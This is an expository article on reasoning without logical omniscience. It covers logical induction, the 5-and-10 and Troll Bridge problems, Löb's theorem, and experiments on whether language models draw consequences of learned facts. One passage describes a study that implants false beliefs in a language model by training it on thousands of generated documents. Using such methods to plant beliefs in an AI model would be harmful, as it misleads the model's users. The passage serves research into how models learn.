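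All of these results concern the long run. Changing the prices on any finite number of days makes no difference to whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so one could price "1 + 1 = 3" at 99 cents for the first million days. The release agent therefore can't use the theory to decide whether to be 95% confident today. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a reasoner's credence in a true universal claim, such as "no input gives a negative result", will approach 1 as the reasoner checks more cases. No computable method can achieve this for every such claim and also have logically consistent beliefs in the limit.

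Even in the long run, the algorithm isn't practical. It finds each day's prices by trying one candidate set after another, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also can't choose which questions to think about, so it couldn't concentrate on the one function that matters for today's release. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory places no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

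### From credences to choices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Its agent faces a series of decisions and considers hypotheses that predict rewards. The agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that correctly predict high rewards. For instance, one hypothesis might predict that the release agent will get an average reward of 10 for publishing whenever the tests pass. If the agent tried this repeatedly and averaged only 4, it could stop relying on the hypothesis without working out what was wrong with it.

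"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality", by Oesterheld and colleagues, doesn't assume that an agent can work out every logical consequence of its situation. That assumption leads to contradictions when the environment contains a description of the agent, as in games where other players predict what the agent will do. The paper also proves a folk theorem, a game-theoretic result about which strategies such agents can settle on when they interact.

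The requirement to keep testing hypotheses is reasonable if mistakes do little harm. But the hypotheses include "publish without running the tests", and an agent can learn the results of following this advice only by sometimes following it. If a single bad release could do irreparable damage, good results in the long run would do little to make up for it.

### Does rationality require logical certainty?

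Many defenders of probabilism accept that no human could be certain of every logical truth, but say that an ideally rational person would be. Dogramaci thinks this confuses two meanings of "ideal". In one sense, a theory idealises by ignoring limits on time and memory, but that doesn't show that the limits have no bearing on what is rational. In the other sense, an ideally rational person never breaks a rule of rationality. Dogramaci sees no reason such a person would have unlimited time or memory, since "calculate faster" isn't a rule of rationality.

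David Christensen argues that eliminating ordinary mistakes in reasoning leads to logical omniscience. In his example, Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger and that she is near one, yet she isn't confident that she is in danger. She is clearly being irrational. If every failure to draw a consequence is a mistake like Kelly's, someone who made no such mistakes would be logically omniscient.

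Dogramaci replies that Kelly's mistake depends on what she ought to care about. He follows Gilbert Harman, who held that people should avoid cluttering their minds with pointless conclusions, such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On Dogramaci's version, people have to believe a consequence of what they know only if they are interested in it, or ought to be, and only if it is simple or they recognise that it follows. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, and the conclusion is one step from what she knows. Fermat's Last Theorem is many steps from anything most people know, and most have no reason to be interested in it.

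Christensen also compares ideal rationality to ideal chess, which is beyond even Garry Kasparov. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move on every turn, whereas a thinker can often leave a question alone. This is a good reply for questions that can be left alone, but it helps less with the release agent, which must either publish today or wait. For such an agent, Dogramaci has to rely on his other condition, that the consequence be simple or recognised.

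Declan Smithies defends omniscience differently, arguing that everyone has justification to believe every logical truth because the logical facts themselves provide it. He also argues that an ideally rational person believes whatever they have justification to believe. Dogramaci leaves the first claim open but rejects the second, because he thinks having justification for a belief permits someone to hold it but doesn't oblige them to.

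Dogramaci proposes replacing the probability axioms with rules about reasoning. If someone is considering a claim together with evidence from which they can know it, they should become certain of it on the basis of that evidence. The release agent would have to be certain that its function was safe only once it was considering a proof of this. Dogramaci doesn't define "can know", but he assumes that it covers simple deductions and excludes distant theorems for which the person has no proof.

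Pettigrew uses Good's theorem on the value of evidence, extended to logical information, to argue that people are irrational if they fail to reason when the expected benefit outweighs the resources required, so he needs no boundary between simple and distant consequences. A logic teacher who doubts a law she could check in seconds is therefore easier to criticise than a beginner who would need an hour. A being that could reason instantly and without using any resources would have to be certain of every logical truth, but not of every fact about the world, because making observations would still take resources.

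Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a requirement for beings without limits, while Dogramaci doubts that anyone ought to perform every possible calculation. Harman's advice against mental clutter gives Dogramaci little support on this point, since a being with unlimited memory would lose nothing by storing pointless conclusions. The two accounts largely agree about the release agent, which may be 95% confident that its function is safe while it still has a month of computation to do. If it already knew, and had in mind, that the tests pass and that the release is safe if they pass, unfinished computation would not excuse doubting that the release was safe.

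## How can an agent choose badly on a conditional it has proved?

An agent can choose badly on a proved conditional when the conditional is true only because the agent doesn't do what the antecedent describes. Such a conditional gives no reason for or against an action, because it would be true with any consequent. But an agent that compares its options by proving conditionals about them may still act on such a conditional, and its action may make the conditional true by making the antecedent false.

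### A choice between 5 and 10 dollars

The standard example is the 5-and-10 problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the situation with two short programs. One represents the world, and pays out 10 if the agent takes the 10 and 5 if it takes the 5. The other is the agent, which has the full text of both programs and follows three rules:

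1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. On finding a proof in which x is greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the 10.

Let S be the sentence "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

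1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent eventually finds a proof and takes 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. It doesn't take 10, so the second half of S has a false antecedent and is true as well.
4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

So far, this shows only what would happen if S were provable. But the agent can go through the same four steps itself, and by Löb's theorem, a system that can prove line 4 can also prove S. The agent then finds the proof and takes 5.

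The agent has made no logical error, since S is true. "If I take 10, I get 10" is also true and provable, but it doesn't trigger the second rule. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S a spurious proof and point out that the agent can't correct its choice by thinking longer.

The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* compares the 5-and-10 problem to a simpler agent that has a harmless option and a fatal one, and takes the fatal one if it can prove that it will. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this, so it takes the fatal option. The second rule in the 5-and-10 problem has the same effect, but it looks like a comparison because it mentions payoffs.

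### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem (1955) applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so Peano arithmetic can prove facts about what a program outputs and about what Peano arithmetic itself can prove. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it, the theorem is:

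If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" (□P → P) only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. Anyone who trusts the system believes □P → P for every P, so it is surprising that the system can't prove this about itself. When P is "0 = 1", □P → P amounts to the claim that the system is consistent. A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

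The proof uses distribution and necessitation, with "provable" in place of "known", and a third principle, □P → □□P (whatever is provable is provably provable). It also needs a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then S", which Gödel's methods supply. Suppose the system proves □S → S.

1. L → (□L → S) is provable, so by necessitation and distribution, □L → □(□L → S).
2. By distribution again, □L → (□□L → □S).
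3. By the third principle, □L → □□L, so □L → □S.
4. Since □S → S, it follows that □L → S.
5. Line 4 is equivalent to L, so L is provable, and by necessitation so is □L.
6. S follows from lines 4 and 5 by detachment.

The standard logics of knowledge have the same three principles if agents know what they know. They also contain KA → A for every sentence A. If the language includes sentences like L about the agent's own knowledge, Löb's argument proves every sentence A, true or false. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and proposes two replacements.

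Self-fulfilling proofs can also lead to good choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Levine describes a program, FairBot, that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P were provable, each FairBot would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so P would be true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and the two FairBots cooperate.

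A real program can't search forever. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P. Without an answer for a particular system, nobody can say in general how long the 5-and-10 agent must search to find its spurious proof.

### Does the order of search matter?

Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" in designing their agent, because it treats the two bills differently. It takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 when it doesn't. A fairer agent would stop at the first proof of any sentence that ranks the options and take whichever option that sentence ranks higher.

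For such an agent, the first line of the argument may fail. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that "S is provable" doesn't imply "the agent finds a proof of S first". The agent might first prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10, and then stop and take the 10. It would have to rule this out to prove that it would take 5 if S were provable. The post adds that an agent built to respond only to proofs that favour 5 is so strange that its bad choice is unsurprising.

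Benson-Tilsen (*UDT with Known Search Order*, 2014) agrees that the search order is crucial. (UDT is updateless decision theory, the theory behind many of these agents.) He marks the two steps in the derivation that go from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find it", and observes that they can't always be correct. If they were, the same reasoning would let the agent prove that it takes 10, which would contradict the proof that it takes 5.

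In his own model, an oracle tells the agent whether any given sentence is provable, and the agent checks the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order. Suppose it checks 5 first for the 5-dollar bill and 0 first for the 10-dollar bill. If it were provable that the agent doesn't take the 10, "if I take the 10, I get 0" would be provable too. The agent would then record payoffs of 5 and 0 and take the 5. So if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the 10, it doesn't take the 10, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the agent instead checks a payoff of 10 first for each bill, it takes the 10.

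The objection therefore shows that the mistake isn't inevitable, but a minor design choice could lead an agent to make it. If the fairer agent tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the correct proof is easy. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) explains why this safeguard is fragile. Suppose the world program does a long calculation before paying out the 10. The correct proof gets longer because it has to cover the calculation. The spurious proof stays about the same length because it doesn't depend on what the program does after the agent takes the 10. In a complicated enough world, the agent may find the spurious proof first.

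In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives proofs from another program, checks them, and acts only on the valid ones. The other program can still make it take the 5 by sending a valid but spurious proof. A release agent that published whenever it received a valid proof that publishing was better than waiting could have the same weakness, because checking the proof would confirm that the conditionals were true without showing that they were a good guide to the choice.

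### Acting on the best provable result

One repair is for the agent to look for every provable conditional of the form "if I take this action, I get this much" and take the action with the highest provable payoff. In the 5-and-10 problem, the agent can prove "if I take 10, I get 10" by reading the world program. A spurious proof that 10 leads to 0 makes no difference, because the agent ignores lower payoffs. Whichever action it takes, it has a proof that the action leads to at least 10. Taking the action makes the conditional's antecedent true, so the agent gets the proved payoff if its axioms are true.

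Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, traces the original mistake to the comparison of actions. An agent that acts whenever it can prove that the action achieves a fixed goal, such as getting at least 7 dollars, avoids the mistake because it relies only on a conditional about the action it takes. But an agent is vulnerable if it takes a fallback option unless it can prove that another action is better. It may prove that if it takes the fallback, its payoff will be low, and so take the other action. The conditional is then true because the agent doesn't take the fallback. A release agent that waits unless it can prove that publishing is better is vulnerable in this way. If it could reason about its own code in enough detail, it might publish because it had proved that if it waited, the result would be worthless, even though waiting was the better option.

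*Troll Bridge*, a post by Abram Demski based on results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, explains a different problem with taking the highest provable payoff. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. The agent stays unless it can prove that crossing has a higher payoff than staying or, under some tie-breaking rules, an equal one.

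1. Suppose the agent has a proof that if it crosses, it gets −10, but it crosses anyway.
2. By its own rules, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing leads to 10 or to 0.
3. Since it does cross, and its axioms are strong enough to prove this by tracing the program, they also prove that it gets two different payoffs. The axioms are therefore inconsistent.
4. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
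5. Therefore, if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.

The agent doesn't cross. Demski considers this choice reasonable, since an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove its axioms consistent and so can't prove the bridge safe. But the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and it has instead proved that the bridge would blow up. It reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

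Some readers defend the agent. According to one commenter, it reasons roughly that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so that its axioms are consistent. Since only inconsistent axioms prove their own consistency, the agent concludes that it had better not cross. Another commenter suggests that the conditional is right for an observer who has read the agent's code and sees it start to cross, but wrong for the agent while it decides. Demski accepts that the argument against the purely logical agent is open to dispute and thinks a version with probabilities is more damaging.

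### Taking the action one has ruled out

The version with probabilities depends on another repair, which Vladimir Nesov proposed. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. People who work on these agents call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

If the agent's axioms are true, it never uses the chicken rule. A proof that it won't take 10 would lead it to take 10, so the axioms would have proved something false. The agent therefore can't prove that it won't take 10, and can't derive "if I take 10, I get 0" from such a proof. Benson-Tilsen shows that in his model, checking the highest possible payoff first for every action has the same effect as the chicken rule, and is the only search order that guarantees the best choice whatever the actual payoffs are.

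He isn't satisfied with the chicken rule, though, because it requires the agent to undermine its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to probabilities. If an agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any result given that action is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The closest equivalent of the rule is for the agent to take any action it assigns probability zero.

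Demski gives this version of the rule to an agent that maximises expected payoff and is certain of everything it can prove, and places it at the troll bridge. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that it gave crossing probability zero. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has a lower expected payoff than staying, so the agent could cross only by using the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing is bad would again make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing is bad.

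This agent refuses to cross even if the explosion would reduce its payoff by only a millionth and a safe crossing would be worth 10. It should weigh a small risk against a large gain, but it has become certain that crossing would lead to the bad result. The argument doesn't require full logical omniscience, only that the agent accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. Demski adds, without giving the proof, that an agent based on logical induction could cross safely for a long time, then find the argument and stop crossing.

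Giving an agent some uncertainty about its own actions doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It may then expect going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning, not because of the path itself. If it goes left for this reason, it has reasoned badly.

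Occasionally trying each action at random gives the agent real evidence, but the results sometimes differ from what would happen if it chose the action deliberately. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might overlook a random theft, but wouldn't hire someone whose code made them steal regularly. The troll at the bridge can likewise treat random exploration as a bad reason to cross.

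Demski's dilemma is that agents that reason in this way are open to spurious proofs without the chicken rule and to the Troll Bridge argument with it. An agent could also avoid the argument by giving proved sentences a probability slightly below 1. But the post *pitfalls with proofs* reports that Demski finds this unprincipled, because an agent's beliefs usually improve when they follow logic more closely.

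### Counterfactuals and short proofs

The agent needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it acted differently. If the agent's code already determines its action, any other action is logically impossible, so the claim is a logical counterfactual. Most theories of counterfactuals don't cover these. On Stalnaker's theory, for example, the truth of "if A, then B" depends on the closest possible world where A is true, and here there is no such world.

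Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if A, then B" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not B", then B may be what would happen if A were true. A false antecedent implies everything, but proofs of the absurd conclusions might be long because they first have to show that the antecedent is false.

Eisenstat refuted this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. In his example, action 2 always pays 5. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise takes action 2. Since Peano arithmetic is presumably consistent, action 1 would pay 10. But Peano arithmetic proves that it would pay 0:

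1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. Then Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. Since the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic must have proved that action 1 leads to 10.
3. Peano arithmetic can also prove that the agent takes action 1, by tracing the program. So it proves that the agent gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

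So "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0" is provable, "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10" is not, and the agent takes action 2. If the agent searches only for proofs up to some length, the correct conditional does have a proof, but it is longer than the limit and much longer than the proof of the wrong conditional.

Eisenstat locates the problem in line 2, which infers from the action that its cause, a successful proof search, occurred. The inference is valid, but an agent working out what an action would lead to should hold the action's causes fixed and follow only its effects. Researchers do this in causal diagrams by cutting the links from an event to its causes. Eisenstat knew of no good equivalent for logical facts.

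*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revises the conjecture by adding true background axioms, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, before comparing proof lengths. This gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example because the added axioms allow a short proof that action 1 leads to 10. But according to a later note at the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too.

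The post about the two bills suggests that, for each action, the agent should consider a copy of itself with the same code, except that the copy takes that action in this one decision. The agent then works out how well each copy does. In the 5-and-10 problem, the copy that takes the 10 gets 10, so the agent takes the 10. A commenter notes that this method requires a clear boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. Demski and Garrabrant describe cases where there isn't one, because the world contains another copy of the agent or someone who can predict it. It is then unclear whether changing the agent's action should also change the other copy's action.

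### Comparing options with material conditionals

An agent takes only one of its options, so every conditional about the others has a false antecedent. If it compares options using material conditionals, it compares the real payoff of the action it takes with whatever payoffs it has proved for the others. Such conditionals can safely show that the agent's action will achieve a goal, as in Fallenstein's example, but not that the action is better than the alternatives.

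The faulty conditional, "If I take 10, I get 0", fails Jackson's test of robustness with respect to its antecedent, since anyone who saw the agent take the 10 would expect it to get 10. But the agent can't apply this test. It is certain it won't take the 10, so it gives the antecedent probability zero, which leaves the conditional probability undefined. And because it never takes the 10, it never gets the observation that would make it drop the conditional.

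### Agents that don't search for proofs

The Löbian arguments apply only to agents that reason about their own decisions and accept the proofs they find. Demski contrasts them with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards without proving anything. If the troll blows up the bridge whenever such an agent explores, the agent may never learn to cross. But if it initially expects a high enough reward from crossing, it crosses and keeps getting the reward. Its failure depends on its starting beliefs and experience, not on a proof like the logical agent's.

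People rarely have this trouble. Someone who is sure to take the 10 might make the strange prediction "I'd have to be blind to take the 5" and still take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant say they study the problem because it shows that nobody has a satisfactory account of how an agent should reason about actions it won't take, even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger sum. Their stated reason is not that they expect intelligent machines to be troubled by predicting their own actions.

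Part of the problem extends to agents that never search for proofs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent stops choosing an option once it thinks badly of it, and may then get no evidence that it was wrong. Suppose a release agent has a note that if it uses the new test runner, the build will fail. It avoids the runner, so it never finds out whether the note is accurate. If the note is wrong, the mistake is easier to correct than the one about the 10-dollar bill, because someone can try the runner on a copy of the project and see whether the build fails.

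## Do language models draw the consequences of what they have learned?

Language models draw some consequences of what they have learned, but they often miss ones that follow in a single step, especially when they must answer immediately from facts learned in training. A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Many software agents use a language model to decide what to do.

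Suppose the release agent is a language model. It may have learned "if the tests pass, the release is safe" in training and stored it in its parameters, or it may find it in its prompt, the text it has been given to work from. It may have to answer immediately, or it may be able to write out its reasoning first. Results differ so much between these situations that "the model can't combine two facts" means little unless the situation is specified.

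### What "knows" can mean for a language model

On one philosophical view, interpretationism, a system has a belief if assuming that it is rational and has that belief predicts its actions well enough. A language model could therefore have beliefs even though it has no list of them for a researcher to read. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used this idea to test nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case had one yes-or-no unknown, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. They asked three questions about how likely a "yes" was and 13 that called for decisions that depended on it.

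Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number, a model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of these questions and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best of these models for a probability gave over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were less consistent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the same decision was presented as a bet.

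So "the model believes that the release is safe" can be a useful description of a capable model. But each test concerned a single unknown, so a model could pass it for A, for A → B and for B while being confident of the first two and doubtful of B.

Beliefs also varied between runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case and then estimate probabilities. About half the variation in the estimates depended on which passage came before. Two copies of a release agent could therefore reach different beliefs about the same release.

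Most experiments on whether models draw consequences use a simpler standard, under which a model has learned a fact if it correctly answers a direct question about it.

### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. For example, a model may learn that Daphne Barrington, an invented person, is the director of "A Journey Through Time", but be unable to name her when asked who directed it. The missing inference is very simple, since both sentences describe the same fact.

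Ordinary training still leaves language models largely unable to reverse facts they have seen in only one direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained fairly small models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, on many facts in both directions and on others in one direction only. The first group gave the models a chance to learn that the relations were reversible, but their accuracy on the unseen reversals of the second group was near 0%.

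The models did better when they were trained to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. On invented celebrities, accuracy rose to 45% for Gemma 3, the 4-billion-parameter model, and reached 86% for BERT-Large, an older model designed for this kind of training. But accuracy fell back to 0% when the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. The models' internal representation of a fact also remained far from that of its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably stored the two directions as separate entries, though their tests could have missed a complicated link between them. Separate storage would mean that the models had learned the reverse as a second fact, without learning how to reverse the first.

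Larger models have the same trouble with stored facts, but much less with facts in the prompt. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to teach it to reason in writing about those facts. The model got better at reversing the facts, but it still did far better when they were in the prompt.

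The model's written reasoning shows why. To name the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model recalled one invented celebrity after another and checked each description. This method uses only the direction the model learned in training, from name to description, and it fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly.

### Combining two stored facts

"When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" is a two-hop question. A model has to combine the fact that Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry with Thierry's date of birth. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so they could not have memorized the answers. The models did well when they could write out their reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, they failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact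 with one they already knew.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, examined the failure in small research models with 124 to 774 million parameters. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. After training, the models correctly answered up to 97% of questions about single facts, but about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts.

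The researchers then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text, in nine different combinations of formats. The best combination raised two-hop accuracy for those people to 76%, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1 or 2% in all nine. Accuracy improved only when the added statements included some that left out the intermediate person's name, as the questions did. Karmim and colleagues infer that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts.

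Frontier models do better. In January 2026 Redwood Research published results on questions about real facts, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. (He died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

These figures are roughly what one would expect if each extra fact added a separate chance to fail. If Gemini 3 Pro correctly joins one fact to the next 60% of the time, it should make two joins in a row 36% of the time, close to the 34% observed. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives about 10%, slightly above the 7% observed. The comparison is rough because the two-hop and three-hop questions used different facts.

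### Why stored facts stay apart

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause inside a small eight-layer model. They trained it on single facts written in symbols, only some of which also appeared in two-hop training examples. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples, even if the first had not, and always failed otherwise.

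Their explanation is that the model looks facts up in its lower layers. On a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate item, such as Thierry. The upper layers then have to find Thierry's birthday, but training on single facts hasn't taught them to do this, because when the model learns "Thierry was born on this date", the lower layers already produce the date and the upper layers only have to pass it on. In support of this explanation, giving the upper layers extra training on single facts, in the form the lower layers produce, substantially improved the model's performance on the questions it had been failing.

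Zhang and colleagues also had the model run its input through the same layers twice, so that the intermediate item could return to the layers that look up facts. The revised model succeeded on every type of two-hop question they tested. Written reasoning may help in a similar way, because once a model has written "Thierry", the name is part of its input.

A second pass isn't always enough. In Zhang and Chen's *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), a model with this design answered almost no two-hop questions whose intermediate item appeared in none of the two-hop training examples. Two new designs, which pass the intermediate item on as if it were a word, answered them almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, their accuracy rose and then fell, although they could still recall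 both facts.

### Two facts in the prompt

Some models can't combine facts even when the facts are in the prompt and don't have to be recalled from training. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens of text and tested them before any further training in reasoning. His two-hop prompt gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three other people, names one of the first three who was born in the same year. The model then has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time.

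The 8-billion-parameter transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, while all the other models stayed within 5 percentage points of guessing. If a model works out some answers and guesses the rest, a score of 50% means it works out only a quarter of the answers. Most of the transformers' advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. With the same amount of unrelated text, they still reported a directly stated birth year at least 99.5% of the time, so they could find the facts but not follow the link between them.

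Commercial models get much more training after this stage, so Allen-Zhu's results don't show how a finished product would perform. He recommends including simple reasoning examples early in training, because these skills can be hard to add later.

### How far an implanted fact spreads

Another way to study consequences is to implant a false belief and see what else changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: asserting the fact in the prompt, editing the model's parameters directly, and training the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true.

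They then gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimating its maintenance budget. Prompting and document training both changed the answers to fit the false fact, while direct editing mostly failed to. A false law of gravity even affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars. Of the two methods that changed the answers, only document training produced beliefs that usually withstood challenges, and these beliefs were weaker when the fact contradicted basic science.

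This looks like far more reasoning than the two-hop experiments found, but here the model could write at length, which gave it room to reason. The documents also came from a detailed description of a world where the fact was true. That description included some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read some of the consequences it later appeared to draw. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a major reason the beliefs spread so widely. Changing one sentence in a release agent's training data might therefore have little effect on what the agent does.

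A learned claim could also affect some tasks but not others. One model used a false inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

### Training on the consequences

If a model doesn't draw the consequences of its training data itself, its developers can write them out and train it on those too. These methods aim for deductive closure, meaning that the model learns what follows from the data as well as what the data contain. Models reason better about documents in their prompt than about documents they were trained on, so in one version researchers put the documents in a model's prompt, have it write down what follows, and add the results to the training data.

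Chaudhry and colleagues compared this method with teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason in writing. They tested both on syllogisms about invented categories, with the same form as "dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, so dogs are warm-blooded." Written reasoning did much better than added consequences, and about as well as putting all the documents in the prompt. The researchers also trained the model on a second set of facts without adding their consequences or practising reasoning about them. On these facts, the model trained on added consequences did no better than one with ordinary training, while the model taught to reason in writing did about as well as before.

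Adding consequences to the training data also has no natural end. In Karmim and colleagues' data, each of the 100,000 people has two relations and six other attributes, which gives 1.2 million two-hop facts, such as "the birthday of X's friend", and 2.4 million three-hop facts. The number doubles with each further hop. Training on two-hop statements didn't help with three-hop questions, where accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% even for the people in those statements.

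Other methods train a model to reason without writing out its steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports one that came close to the accuracy of written reasoning on two-hop questions and took less time. Like written reasoning, the method improves how a model uses facts when answering a question, rather than storing every answer in advance.

### Testing a conditional: Wason's selection task

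Using a conditional is different from checking whether it is true. In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a task in which people choose which cases could show that a conditional is false. A version for the release agent has four cards, each with a test result on one side and whether the release is safe on the other. The rule is "if the tests pass, the release is safe".

| Visible side | What the other side could show | Turn it over? |
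|---|---|---|
| The tests passed | The release was unsafe, so the rule is false | Yes |
| The tests failed | Nothing that would make the rule false | No |
| The release was safe | Nothing that would make the rule false | No |
| The release was unsafe | The tests passed, so the rule is false | Yes |

Only a release that passed its tests and was unsafe, as in w2, can falsify the rule. In the original task, with rules about numbers and letters, fewer than 10% of people choose the right two cards. Many choose the equivalents of "the tests passed" and "the release was safe". Wason attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule. Later psychologists instead proposed matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards the rule mentions. If the rule is "if the tests pass, the release is *not* safe", people still tend to choose the "safe" card, which is now correct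 because that card can falsify the rule.

Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 160 new problems of this kind to nine models with public parameters. Half the rules were descriptive, like Wason's, and half were deontic, meaning they were about what someone must or must not do, such as "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves". The table shows how often five of the models chose exactly the right cards when given no worked examples.

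| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 70% |
| Qwen3 32B | 98.8% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67.5% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% | 12.5% |

Every model did better on deontic rules than on descriptive ones, as people do. Most did better than people on descriptive rules, but the best score with any type of prompt was 75%. Gemma 3 4B scored below 16.7%, the rate expected from choosing two cards at random. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey by Song, Han and Goodman, describes a related effect, in which models reason less well about abstract or unfamiliar subjects.

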